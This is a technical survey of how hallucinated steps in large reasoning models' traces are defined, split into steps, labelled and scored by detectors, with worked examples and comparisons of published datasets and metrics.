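# Detecting Hallucinated Steps in the Reasoning Traces of Large Reasoning Models

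## Reasoning traces and what counts as a hallucinated step

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series are early examples. Developers typically train such models by reinforcement learning on outcomes, in which the model attempts a problem and earns a reward when the final answer is right, regardless of the steps that led to it. A hallucinated step is, roughly, a step that introduces false or unsupported content. Research groups define the term differently, and the definition they choose determines which errors a detector learns to find.

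A trace reads more like scratch paper than a finished proof. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split 1,260 traces from five models into small units and sorted them by function. The functions include inferring or calculating, planning the next move, recalling a fact, restating something, expressing doubt about an earlier unit and making an assumption. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 456 units. Assumptions matter for detection because a proof by contradiction deliberately starts from a false premise, which a detector that flags every false sentence would wrongly flag.

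Here is a constructed example. A train leaves at 9:40, arrives at 13:15 and averages 60 km/h; how far does it travel?

1. From 9:40 to 13:40 is 4 hours, and the train arrives 25 minutes before 13:40.
2. 4 hours less 25 minutes is 3 hours 25 minutes.
3. At 60 km/h the train covers one kilometre a minute.
4. Wait, 4 hours less 25 minutes is 3 hours 35 minutes, which is 215 minutes.
5. So the train travels 215 km.

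A trace may make an error in step 2, correct it in step 4, and still reach the right answer. Such corrections are common in real traces. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 local checks per trace, in which the model rechecks part of its work mid-solution, and 6.1 checks of an answer it had already reached.

### Competing definitions

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition, under which a step is hallucinated if it introduces incorrect or unsupported information. Each step is labeled 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if not, and the detector uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability of a 1. An error counts even if it is implausible or does no harm later. Read literally, the definition also covers a lucky guess that the model states as fact, since nothing supports it.

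Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, use a narrower definition. They apply the term to whole traces whose reasoning is coherent and persuasive but contains a logical or factual error. They used GPT-4o-Mini to discard wrong traces whose reasoning was openly illogical. They then gave borderline traces to human readers with a time limit, from three minutes for multi-step factual questions to eight for science, and kept the wrong traces that readers judged correct as hallucinations. This method targets the errors most likely to mislead a user, but it also makes the label depend on the reader. The annotators had backgrounds in computer science and the science questions were at PhD level, so a trace that fooled them in eight minutes might not fool a chemist.

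In mathematics the usual test is simpler. Under process supervision, where a model learns from a correctness label on every step, a step passes if it is mathematically right. Even in mathematics, though, the term "hallucination" has widened. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, sort errors in mathematical solutions into six types: calculation errors, fabrications (claims that nobody can verify against the world or the context), and conflicts with the user's information, the user's instructions, earlier steps or known facts. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is stricter still, and lists random guessing and skipped steps as flaws alongside outright mistakes.

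For models that reason from supplied documents, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines a step as faithful to its context if every claim in it is supported by the documents or follows from them by valid deduction. A true fact that the model recalls from training therefore fails unless the documents support or imply it. The paper distinguishes this from process faithfulness, which is whether the written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace with no false statements can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and detectors of hallucinated steps do not address that problem.

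The same step can be a hallucination under one definition and not under another. Lu and colleagues print a real trace on the question of when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. The model identifies Descartes, then digresses to his birthplace, which it puts near a modern city called "Herveyn" that does not exist. It then gives the correct dates, 1596 to 1650. The Herveyn step is hallucinated by Lu's definition and is labeled that way in the dataset. It falls outside Sun's definition because the passage is barely coherent and the trace ends in the right answer. A check for mathematical errors would not apply, since the step contains no calculation or derivation, though the step would count as fabrication in Li's wider taxonomy.

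Sun's definition is a good starting point for warning readers about convincing but wrong traces. Lu's is better for stopping a model soon after its first false premise, or the mathematical definition if the task is mathematics.

### Step, prefix, trace and answer

Even with a fixed definition of hallucination, a detector can assign four kinds of label. A step label applies only to the current segment. A prefix label shows whether the reasoning up to and including that segment rests on an uncorrected error. A trace label covers the whole chain, and an answer label shows whether the final answer matches a reference.

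In the train example, the step labels are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the prefix labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. They differ at step 3, which is true but follows a wrong duration that the model has not yet corrected. The final answer is correct, but the trace label depends on the rule used. *Beyond Correctness* treats reasoning as flawed if any earlier step is invalid, even when the answer is right, so this trace fails. Lu and colleagues use the last prefix label for the whole chain, so the trace passes because that label is 0.

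The choice of object changes how common hallucination appears to be. These are the shares of hallucinated items that Lu and colleagues report for three small models, of which only the DeepSeek one is a reasoning model in the sense used here:

| Model | Steps | Prefixes | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.0% | 50.7% | 66.6% |
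| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.7% | 27.6% | 48.3% |

Prefixes have a higher hallucination rate than steps because one wrong step makes every later prefix count as hallucinated until the model corrects the error. The last column should be read with caution because Lu's group discarded any trace whose final prefix label disagreed with the correctness of its answer. Their data therefore exclude traces that reach the right answer although their last prefix is labeled hallucinated, a case many users of a detector would care about.

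It is not rare for a trace with an unfaithful step to reach the correct answer. In the test set of Pham and colleagues, 49.5% of the traces with at least one such step did so. They had picked traces on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning in 50% to 69% of the traces with correct answers. It counted reasoning as flawed if it fell below a cut-off on the paper's own score. The two results can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of traces with a bad step that reach a correct answer, and the second is the share of correct answers that come with bad reasoning.

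*PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, uses the second form. Selecting preferred training examples by final answer alone left 19.8% of them with a correct answer but a flawed step. Selecting them with a step-level scorer reduced that share to 10.7%.

A reasoning trace can contain hallucinations and still reach the right answer, or contain none and reach a wrong one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found both cases in *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, where they ran a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on school-level word problems and had GPT-4o label the reasoning.

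Some mismatches come from errors in the reference answer. Lu and colleagues present one trace as a catastrophic collapse. The puzzle asks for the order of five golfers and states that Mya finished second-to-last. The model contradicts itself for about twenty-five steps, then picks option D, that Mya finished second-to-last. The reference answer is C, that Dan finished second-to-last, which the puzzle's premises rule out. The steps are bad, but the model's answer is right, and the label at the end of the trace is wrong because it follows the reference.

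Lee and colleagues found that most erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces play no part in deriving the final answer, and that when a model explicitly corrects an earlier statement, the correction is more likely to be right than the original. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that a wrong first step made a wrong final answer likely, and calls the self-correction of reasoning models overstated. These findings can be reconciled because the two studies count different things as steps. Lee's steps are sentences or parts of sentences, hundreds to a trace, and many are side calculations, where an error is often harmless. The first steps in the other study closely resemble the final conclusion, so an error there is closer to a wrong first attempt at the whole problem and is usually harmful.

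### Kinds of detector and what they need

A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. Once trained on labelled steps, it can score each new step as the reasoning model writes it. A process reward model is a separate model trained to score every step of a solution for correctness, while the older outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. A critic model is a language model prompted or trained to read a trace and point out its errors.

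Probes need access to the model's activations, which in practice means having the weights. Lu and colleagues state that their method does not apply directly to models available only through an API, and Sun and colleagues report the same limit for their detector, which computes a score from late layers and attention. Process reward models and critics need only text: the question, the trace and, for a test of context faithfulness, the source documents. Methods based on token probabilities need the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, but no activations.

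When a model is closed, a detector can run the model's text through an open model and use the open model's internal features instead. According to Lu and colleagues, an earlier method called LLM-Check uses a proxy for GPT-4 in this way. This is only a partial solution because the features describe how the proxy represents the text, which may differ from what happened inside the model that wrote it.

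All of these methods need the raw trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the full text, and this includes DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B, the three reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied. The provider of a closed model decides whether customers receive the raw trace, a summary or only the answer. That policy can change between versions, so a builder has to check the current documentation for the model in use. A summary is a poor substitute because it may omit the step that contains the error, and the position of the first error in a summary does not show where the error is in the trace.

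### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 steps, 140 of them hallucinated. These counts are invented, but the share of hallucinated steps is close to that of the DeepSeek model above.

| | Hallucinated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 90/150, or 0.60. Recall, the share of hallucinated steps that the detector flags, is 90/140, or 0.64. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.62. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.89, only 0.03 above what a detector that never flags anything would score.

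In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, experts checked the 15 flags that a language-model judge raised inside correct answers. Seven flags marked true errors, a precision of 0.47. Together with an arithmetic checker, the judge found 36% of the flawed steps, at a precision of 0.70.

Unlike the first three measures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold the builder sets for flagging an item. It is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucinated item higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if two hallucinated steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the hallucinated step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

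AUROC compares one item from each class, so unlike precision, it does not depend on the base rate, the share of items that are hallucinated. If the detector in the table kept the same recall and false alarm rate on traces where only 20 steps in 1,000 are hallucinated, it would catch about 13 of the 20 and raise about 68 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.16, while its AUROC could stay the same. A high base rate inflates F1. When 73.5% of final answers are hallucinated, as for Llama above, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.85.

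Step-level scores also depend on how a trace is divided into steps. Lu and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, while Lee and colleagues sometimes cut a sentence in two. The same trace with the same mistakes can therefore have different numbers of correct and hallucinated steps, and a different base rate of hallucinated steps.

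## Splitting a trace into steps

Researchers have not settled on one way to divide a reasoning trace into steps. *TRACES* (2026), a paper about stopping a model once it has reasoned enough, sorts current methods into four groups. The first group splits the trace at tokens or sentences. The second splits it at paragraph breaks, which seems to be the most common choice. The third uses boundaries produced during generation, for example by prompting the model to write a special marker between thoughts. The fourth has a language model divide the text.

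This invented trace shows how the rules differ. The question asks how fast a train went, in metres per second, while it was moving.

> The train covers 120 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 60 km/h. But the question asks for metres per second.
>
> 60 × 1000 / 3600 = 16.7. Wait, it stopped for half an hour. So it moved for 1.5 hours.
>
> The speed is 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s.

The first speed is wrong because it ignores the train's half-hour stop. The model converts that speed to metres per second before it accounts for the stop.

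### Rules for placing the boundaries

The simplest rule starts a new step at each blank line, where the model wrote two newlines in a row. This splits the train trace into three steps, one for each paragraph. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this rule because reasoning models seem to produce these breaks on their own. To save computation, it also limits a trace to 100 steps by merging neighbouring steps. A trace with 140 paragraphs becomes 60 single paragraphs and 40 pairs, so steps in long traces hold more text than steps in short ones.

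*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested whether the reasoning changes at blank lines. Three language models voted on whether the text moved on to something new at 200 blank lines sampled from each of two datasets of traces. It did at 33.5% of the blank lines in one dataset and 28.0% in the other. As a control, the models compared the beginning and end of a step, meaning the text between two blank lines, and found a change in only 2.5% and 1.0% of cases. Steps split this way therefore tend to stay on one subject, but about seven in ten blank lines fall in the middle of a thought.

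Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, add a condition. Their system has several language models read a trace and agree on its errors, and it numbers the steps so that each model can cite the one at fault. A blank line counts as a boundary only if the text before it ends in a full stop, an exclamation mark or a question mark. As a regular expression, a notation for searching text, the rule is:

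`(?<=[.!?])\s*\n\s*\n+`

The part in brackets checks the character before the break, and the rest matches two or more newlines with any spaces around them. The check is meant to avoid splitting code and multi-line algebra, where a model may leave a blank line between lines that belong together but seldom ends them with a full stop. In the train trace, both blank lines follow a full stop, so the pattern gives the same three steps. It still needs a blank line, so it doesn't help with a model that uses single newlines. Wang and colleagues list the same weakness for plain blank-line splitting. The pattern also doesn't split after a paragraph that ends in a colon or a displayed equation.

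Cue-word rules split a trace at words that often mark a turn in the reasoning. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) use a fixed set of markers, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Each marker is kept as the start of a new step. A trace with no markers counts as a single step. Joining the steps in order restores the original text.

Splitting at the five cue words that Sun and colleagues use ("wait", "but", "however", "hmm" and "alternatively") again gives the train trace three steps, but they differ from the paragraphs. The first ends at 60 km/h, the second runs from "But" to 16.7, and the third runs from "Wait" to the end.

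*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses a stricter variant. Its list includes phrases such as "Not sure", "Going back" and "Backtrack", and a phrase marks a boundary only if it follows a blank line. This variant finds no boundaries in the train trace because "But" and "Wait" both fall in the middle of a paragraph.

Lu and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, which gives six steps here. A basic version of this rule splits the trace after any full stop, exclamation mark or question mark that is followed by a space or newline. *TRACES* describes sentences as a poor unit for complex problems, since one step of a mathematical argument often takes several sentences.

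A language model can also place the boundaries. *StepWiser* (2025) gives the model written rules. A step should serve a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing a calculation, and its lines should follow one another without interruption. A new step begins when the work enters a new phase, such as when it moves from solving to checking. *StepWiser* then trains a model on the segmented text to divide its own reasoning. The rules allow more than one way to split the train trace, since the sentence that begins with "But" could close the first step or open the second.

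Wang's group considered using a language model to split traces but decided against it, because repeated runs on the same trace can give different boundaries and the model may change the wording as it copies the text. Numbering the sentences and asking the model only for the numbers at which new steps begin avoids the wording changes, but the boundaries can still vary between runs.

Sun's group combines cue words with layout in two stages:

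1. Cut the trace at each of the five cue words.
2. Cut each piece again at the delimiter that the prompt told the model to put between steps.

If the delimiter is a blank line, the train trace has five steps. The first three are the sentence with 60 km/h, the sentence with "But" and the sentence with 16.7. The fourth is the two sentences from "Wait" to "1.5 hours", and the fifth is the last paragraph. When a paragraph starts with a cue word, both stages cut at the same place, and the code has to discard the empty piece between the cuts.

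It is unclear which delimiter the prompt specified. Sun and colleagues describe it as a double newline, but the prompts in the same appendix appear to specify a single newline for mathematics and multi-hop questions, and the science prompt has a single newline followed by what looks like half of another. A character lost in typesetting could explain the mismatch. If the model was told to use single newlines, the second stage would split the trace only at the blank lines the model happened to write, and the labeled steps in ReTruthQA, the dataset Sun's group built, would be longer than the description suggests. Anyone who reuses the rule should count both kinds of break in the traces before choosing a delimiter.

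Asking the model for delimiters also makes the splitting rule depend on the prompt. In ordinary use, the prompt may not include this instruction, and the traces may then break in other places. A detector trained on the prompted traces would then receive steps of a different length.

The rules also differ in how soon they end a step, which matters for a detector that runs while the model is writing. A blank line or the end of a sentence ends a step immediately. A cue-word rule keeps the step open until the next cue word, so in the train trace the detector couldn't score anything after "Wait" until the trace ended. A limit of 100 steps per trace can't be applied during generation, because the merging depends on the length of the finished trace.

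### Step size and the base rate

Suppose an annotator marks two sentences of the train trace as wrong, the one that gives 60 km/h and the one that gives 16.7. Any step that contains either sentence counts as hallucinated. The last column of the table shows the F1 of a detector that flags every step.

| Rule | Steps | Hallucinated steps | Base rate | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
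| Cue word after a blank line | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Blank lines | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.80 |
| End of sentence, then blank line | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Cue words | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Cue words, then blank lines | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.57 |
| Sentences | 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.50 |

The text and its errors are the same in every row, but the useless detector's F1 rises by 0.30 when the builder splits at blank lines instead of by sentence. F1 and precision are therefore not comparable between papers that split traces differently. Even AUROC can change with the splitting rule, because the rule determines what text each item contains.

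If each sentence is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a step of n sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Lu and colleagues report a sentence-level error rate of 13.7% for the distilled DeepSeek model. At that rate, 36% of three-sentence steps and 52% of five-sentence steps would contain an error. These estimates are probably too high, because real errors tend to cluster. Later sentences often repeat a wrong figure, for example. For steps of equal length, the true rate must lie between p and np, which is 13.7% to 41% for three sentences.

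In the train example, finer steps lower the step-level rate but raise the prefix-level rate. If the trace counts as repaired once it gives 80 km/h, two of three prefixes (67%) are hallucinated under the blank-line rule, four of five (80%) under the two-stage rule, and five of six (83%) when each sentence is a step. In general, the prefix-level rate depends mainly on how much of the trace lies between an error and its repair, so changing the rule can raise or lower it.

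Published datasets differ widely in step size. Wang's group tested its system on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 human-labelled solutions to competition problems. The solutions average about 9.3 steps, of which 3.9 are wrong, a base rate of 42%. Lu's DeepSeek traces average 32 steps, with a base rate of 13.7%. Step size may explain part of the gap, but the problems, models and labelling also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

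Finer steps also take more work to label, and some are hard to judge alone. An annotator who sees only "So it moved for 1.5 hours" can't tell whether it is right without knowing how long the journey and the stop were.

### How the rules fail

The word "but" often joins two halves of an ordinary sentence. The reasoning does not change direction in "the estimate is close but too high", yet a search that ignores capitalisation splits the sentence in two. A search that ignores word boundaries also finds "but" inside "distribution" and "attribute". Matching only the capitalised word avoids these errors, but even "But" may not mark a change of direction. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* reports that small distilled models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, tend to use "But" as conversational filler. Similarly, the "But"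 sentence in the train trace only recalls the unit requested in the question.

Even a cue word that marks a real turn gives little information about the kind of turn. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method that tracks the state of a solution as a tree, tested whether words such as "alternatively" show that a model gave up too early on a promising line of reasoning. Expert annotators confirmed only 27% of the steps that these words flagged. In about half of the flagged steps, the model was right to abandon the branch because it had no correct solution. A cue word is a reasonable place to look for a boundary but weak evidence that something went wrong nearby, and a detector can learn to react to the word instead of the reasoning.

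Several cue words can also appear in a row. "Hmm, wait, but the train stopped" contains three of Sun's five, and applying the rule literally makes "Hmm" and "wait" separate steps. Such fragments are rarely labelled wrong, so they lower the base rate of wrong steps. A minimum step length prevents this. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) merges short pieces, using a threshold of 100 characters, on the view that two markers close together often belong to one argument. No sentence in the train trace reaches 100 characters, so the threshold has to suit the traces being split, or it will merge an error with its correction.

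That paper also compiles a separate marker list for each model, since models differ in the words they favour. To build the lists, the researchers read some of the traces and had GPT-5 Mini extract keywords from them. They then ran the splitter on 545 traces of graduate-level science questions and compared the result with GPT-5 Mini's segmentation. The two agreed on 91.5% of the steps. Another 8.4%, about five per trace, were steps that the splitter should have divided further.

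The average doesn't show that in 13.3% of the traces, more than a tenth of the steps were wrongly split. The test may also overstate the splitter's accuracy, since GPT-5 Mini helped choose the markers and then supplied the reference.

Traces in languages other than English cause a larger version of the same problem. The cue words that Sun's group uses are English, so they don't appear in a trace written in Chinese, and under Hammoud's rule a trace without markers becomes one step. The pattern from *Reasoning Jury* also fails on Chinese, because the Chinese full stop is a different character from the one in the pattern. Splitting on blank lines still works. To split on sentences or cue words, a builder needs punctuation and word lists for each language the model uses, including any it switches to partway through a trace.

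Rules that rely on layout fail on code and algebra. Wang and colleagues note that a blank line can fall in the middle of a program, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. An annotator can't sensibly label half a function, because it is neither true nor false. Rules that split at sentence endings tend to make steps too long instead, since a block of code may contain no sentence endings and become one very long step.

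Cue-word rules may work better on mathematics than on code. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* reports that its splitter stays reliable on mathematical problems because reasoning models accompany their derivations with prose that contains the usual cue words. The researchers did not test it on coding tasks. A practical remedy is to replace each code block and displayed equation with a placeholder, split the remaining text, and put the originals back.

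Splitting a trace at every full stop also splits decimals. The train trace becomes nine pieces, one of them just "7.", because 16.7, 1.5 and 22.2 each break in two. Requiring a space or newline after the full stop fixes the decimals, but abbreviations such as "approx. 17" and the numbers in a numbered list need further exceptions.

The splitting failure that matters most for a hallucination detector is putting an error and its repair in the same step. Under the blank-line rule, the second paragraph of the train trace gives the wrong value, 16.7, and then begins to correct it. The paragraph is labelled hallucinated, although it ends on the way to the right answer. A probe therefore receives a mixture of the error and the repair. Lu's probe averages the hidden states within a step and gives the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first, so its input here would lean towards the repair.

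Long steps can also conflict with data-cleaning rules. Lu and colleagues call it a paradox when the prefix label returns to correct at a hallucinated step, and they discard the trace if this happens after a long run of hallucinated prefixes, typically five or more. This pattern usually indicates a labelling mistake when each step is a single sentence, but it can be a normal correction when steps are paragraphs, so the same filter would discard valid traces in which the model recovered.

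The control in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* suggests that few paragraphs change course midway. But it compared only about the first 35 tokens of each step with about the last 35, and the judges looked for a general change of thought, so they might have missed a quick correction of one number.

Some detectors also use a step's position, which depends on the splitting rule. Sun and colleagues' detector measures how much a score varies over the first half of the steps, rounded up, so the rule changes which part of the trace it measures. The two-stage rule splits the train trace into five steps, and the detector uses the first three, ending just before "Wait". Splitting at blank lines gives three steps, and the detector uses the first two, which include the start of the correction.

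### Comparisons between rules

No published study appears to run the same hallucination detector under several splitting rules. Lu's group compared ways of combining the hidden states but always used sentences as steps. Wang's group scored its system against the benchmarks' step boundaries, which is fair to the systems it compared but leaves its own splitting pattern untested. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a study of how evenly information is spread over a trace, defends splitting at blank lines partly by citing PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled solutions whose steps are separated by newlines. It also concedes that direct evidence for any splitting rule is limited.

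The nearest comparison comes from *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), which trains a reasoning model with the help of a second model that judges slices of its traces. The researchers tried three ways of cutting the slices and measured the trained model's score on AIME 2024:

| Rule for cutting slices | AIME 2024 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Windows of fixed length | 58.7 | 19 hours |
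| Language model | 61.6 | 35 hours |
| Line breaks and cue words, with length limits | 61.3 | 19 hours |

The language model nearly doubled the training time for a gain of 0.3 points. Fixed windows did worse by 2.6 points, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gap is less than one problem. The experiment gives a builder some reason to prefer a fast rule with length limits. It does not show which rule helps a detector find errors, because the scores measure how well the trained model solves problems.

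### Checks before labelling

Labels are expensive, and changing the splitting rule can make them useless, so the rule should be checked before annotation begins. If annotators mark the exact sentence or character position of each error, a script can later work out the step labels for any coarser rule without new annotation. Paragraph labels cannot be converted into sentence labels this way, because they do not show which sentence was wrong.

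The first check is to plot step lengths in tokens and the number of steps per trace, for each model and kind of task. A cluster of steps with only two or three tokens usually comes from runs of cue words or from broken decimals. A trace that comes out as one step probably uses single newlines or another language. Step lengths should also be compared between traces that end in right and wrong answers, because if the wrong ones have longer steps, a detector can score well by measuring length. The same script should check that the steps, when joined, reproduce the original trace.

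A sample of the splits should then be checked by hand. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* provides a useful design, which samples 10 positions from each of 20 traces, but people should judge them instead of language models. With 200 independent positions, an error rate near one third has a margin of about 6.5 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because positions from the same trace resemble one another. Half of the sample should come from places where the rule made no cut, since checking only the cuts can't reveal a missed boundary. The sample should also include code, the longest traces and every language in use, and the results should be reported for each trace as well as an overall average.

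The last check is to score the detector under a second splitting rule, such as splitting by sentence if the main rule splits at blank lines. This requires a small labelled pilot set, and the builder should retrain any probe on the new steps. The report should give the base rate and the F1 of flagging every step next to each result. If two detectors swap ranks when the rule changes, the results do not support a general claim that either is better. A measure that ignores step boundaries, such as the number of tokens between the first error and the next flag, can then show whether the difference comes from the detectors or from how the trace was split.

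## Labelling each step as truthful or hallucinated

Training and testing a detector both require labelled steps. The labels can come from people who read the trace, from rollouts (new continuations that a model generates from a given point in the trace), or from a language model that reads the whole trace and marks the hallucinated steps. Each source produces its own kinds of errors, and a detector trained on the labels learns those errors too.

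### Labels from people

OpenAI released the dataset PRM800K with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labellers marked whether the steps of model-written solutions were correct and sound. The raw version has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing the quality-control items and the steps that labellers could not judge leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that these solutions answer 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers had to match at least 75% of the reference labels in a screening test to join the project, but this threshold doesn't show how often two labellers agreed on ordinary items.

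OpenAI chose the solutions in PRM800K in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers judged several alternative continuations at each step. In the second, OpenAI gave labellers the wrong solutions that its current process reward model rated highest. Most of the labelled solutions are therefore wrong, with errors that were hard for a 2023 process reward model to detect.

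Solutions in PRM800K's second phase also stop early, at the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore counted only 90 complete solutions in the test data, all from the first phase. A detector can't learn from the truncated solutions how a model recovers from an error.

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from the harder sets MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest step that contained an error, or recorded that the solution had none. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification.

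Even these annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so Zheng's group gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the group added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed, and dropped the solution if no three did. The group discarded about 30% of the solutions over the whole process. The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed on the solutions that remained.

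| Source of problem | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first three readers agreed 66% of the time across all 3,400 solutions, or roughly 46% if the discarded 30% are counted as disagreements. These readers were experts who had the reference solution, and the solutions average only five to nine steps. Agreement on a trace of several hundred sentences is probably lower. Dropping the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the benchmark easier than the traces a detector will be used on.

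To score a detector, ProcessBench numbers the steps from 0 and asks for one index, that of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Let A be the accuracy on solutions with an error and B the accuracy on solutions without one. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2AB / (A + B)

A detector that finds the exact step in 60% of the faulty solutions and clears 80% of the sound ones scores 0.69. One that always outputs −1 scores zero, since A is zero. This F1 is not comparable to the F1 of precision and recall. The rule gives no credit for a near miss, such as flagging the step after the error. A detector that outputs a probability for every step needs a way to choose one index. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step at which the estimated probability that the reasoning so far is valid falls below 0.5.

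ProcessBench also measures how often solutions with a correct final answer contain an error in their steps. Annotators found one in 3.5% of such solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Inferring step labels from the final answer alone will therefore work worst on the hardest problems.

The solutions in both datasets are short compared with the traces of reasoning models. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a dataset of long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its 1,236 traces average 4,418 tokens and cover mathematics (562), programming (373), physics, chemistry and biology (154 in total), and general reasoning (147). He, Li and colleagues thought that single steps were too many and too small for people to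 label, so they split each trace at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. Traces have 16 sections on average.

DeltaBench's annotators, who had master's degrees or doctorates, recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, whether it helped to reach the right answer, whether it contained an error, and whether it reflected on earlier work and did so correctly. For each section with an error, they also marked the first step where the error occurs, explained it and wrote a correction. DeltaBench therefore labels errors throughout a trace, whereas ProcessBench labels only the first. The annotators found about 67.8% of the reflections useless, so a model rechecking its work is weak evidence that it has fixed anything.

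For DeltaBench, He et al. first used automatic checks to pick traces that were likely to contain errors, so the dataset's error rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. In the main text, they give no agreement rate between annotators and acknowledge that some subjective bias may remain.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models for *When the Chain Breaks*, and their findings give some idea of why long traces are hard to label. Each participant read an example trace that contained errors and tried to understand it, find the wrong steps and work out their causes. One started with the model's plan, another with its key assumptions and results, and a third with passages where the model repeated itself. Several said the trace was too long or lacked a summary. Four could not trace conclusions back to their premises, a difficulty Chen's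 group links to self-corrections and branching. Participants had little beyond web searches and their own knowledge for checking claims.

Nine people are too few to give a reliable error rate, but their complaints suggest what an annotation tool should provide. It can show each step beside its premises and, as Zheng's group did, include a reference solution. Chen's group built a tool that draws the links between premises and conclusions and flags suspect steps. In interviews with 16 participants, the group found that the tool helped people locate errors better than plain text did. For labelling, I would keep the links and hide the flags, because an annotator who sees a flag may simply accept it.

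### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) proposed a way to do without them. Take the first t steps of a solution, have a model continue from there N times, and compare each final answer with the reference answer. The score of the prefix is the share of continuations that succeed:

μₜ = (number of continuations that reach the reference answer) / N

In an example from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), two of three rollouts from a prefix are correct, so the prefix scores 0.67. A threshold then turns the score into a label.

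The score measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, which is also how *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) interprets it. This can differ from whether the step is true. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 but corrects the error and reaches the right answer in 14 of 16 continuations. The prefix scores 0.88 and looks sound, although its last step is false. A correct first step on a problem the model can't solve scores near zero and looks wrong. The labels also depend on which model generates the continuations, since a stronger one would reach the right answer from more prefixes.

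Hard problems can be partly handled by comparing each prefix with the one before it and faulting a step only if it lowers the chance of success. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains models to write tests for code, uses such a relative threshold, but applies a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to the first step and to any step that follows a prefix with a score of zero. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46, or about 10%. They started from the existing labels, so people labelling from scratch might well have disagreed with them more often.

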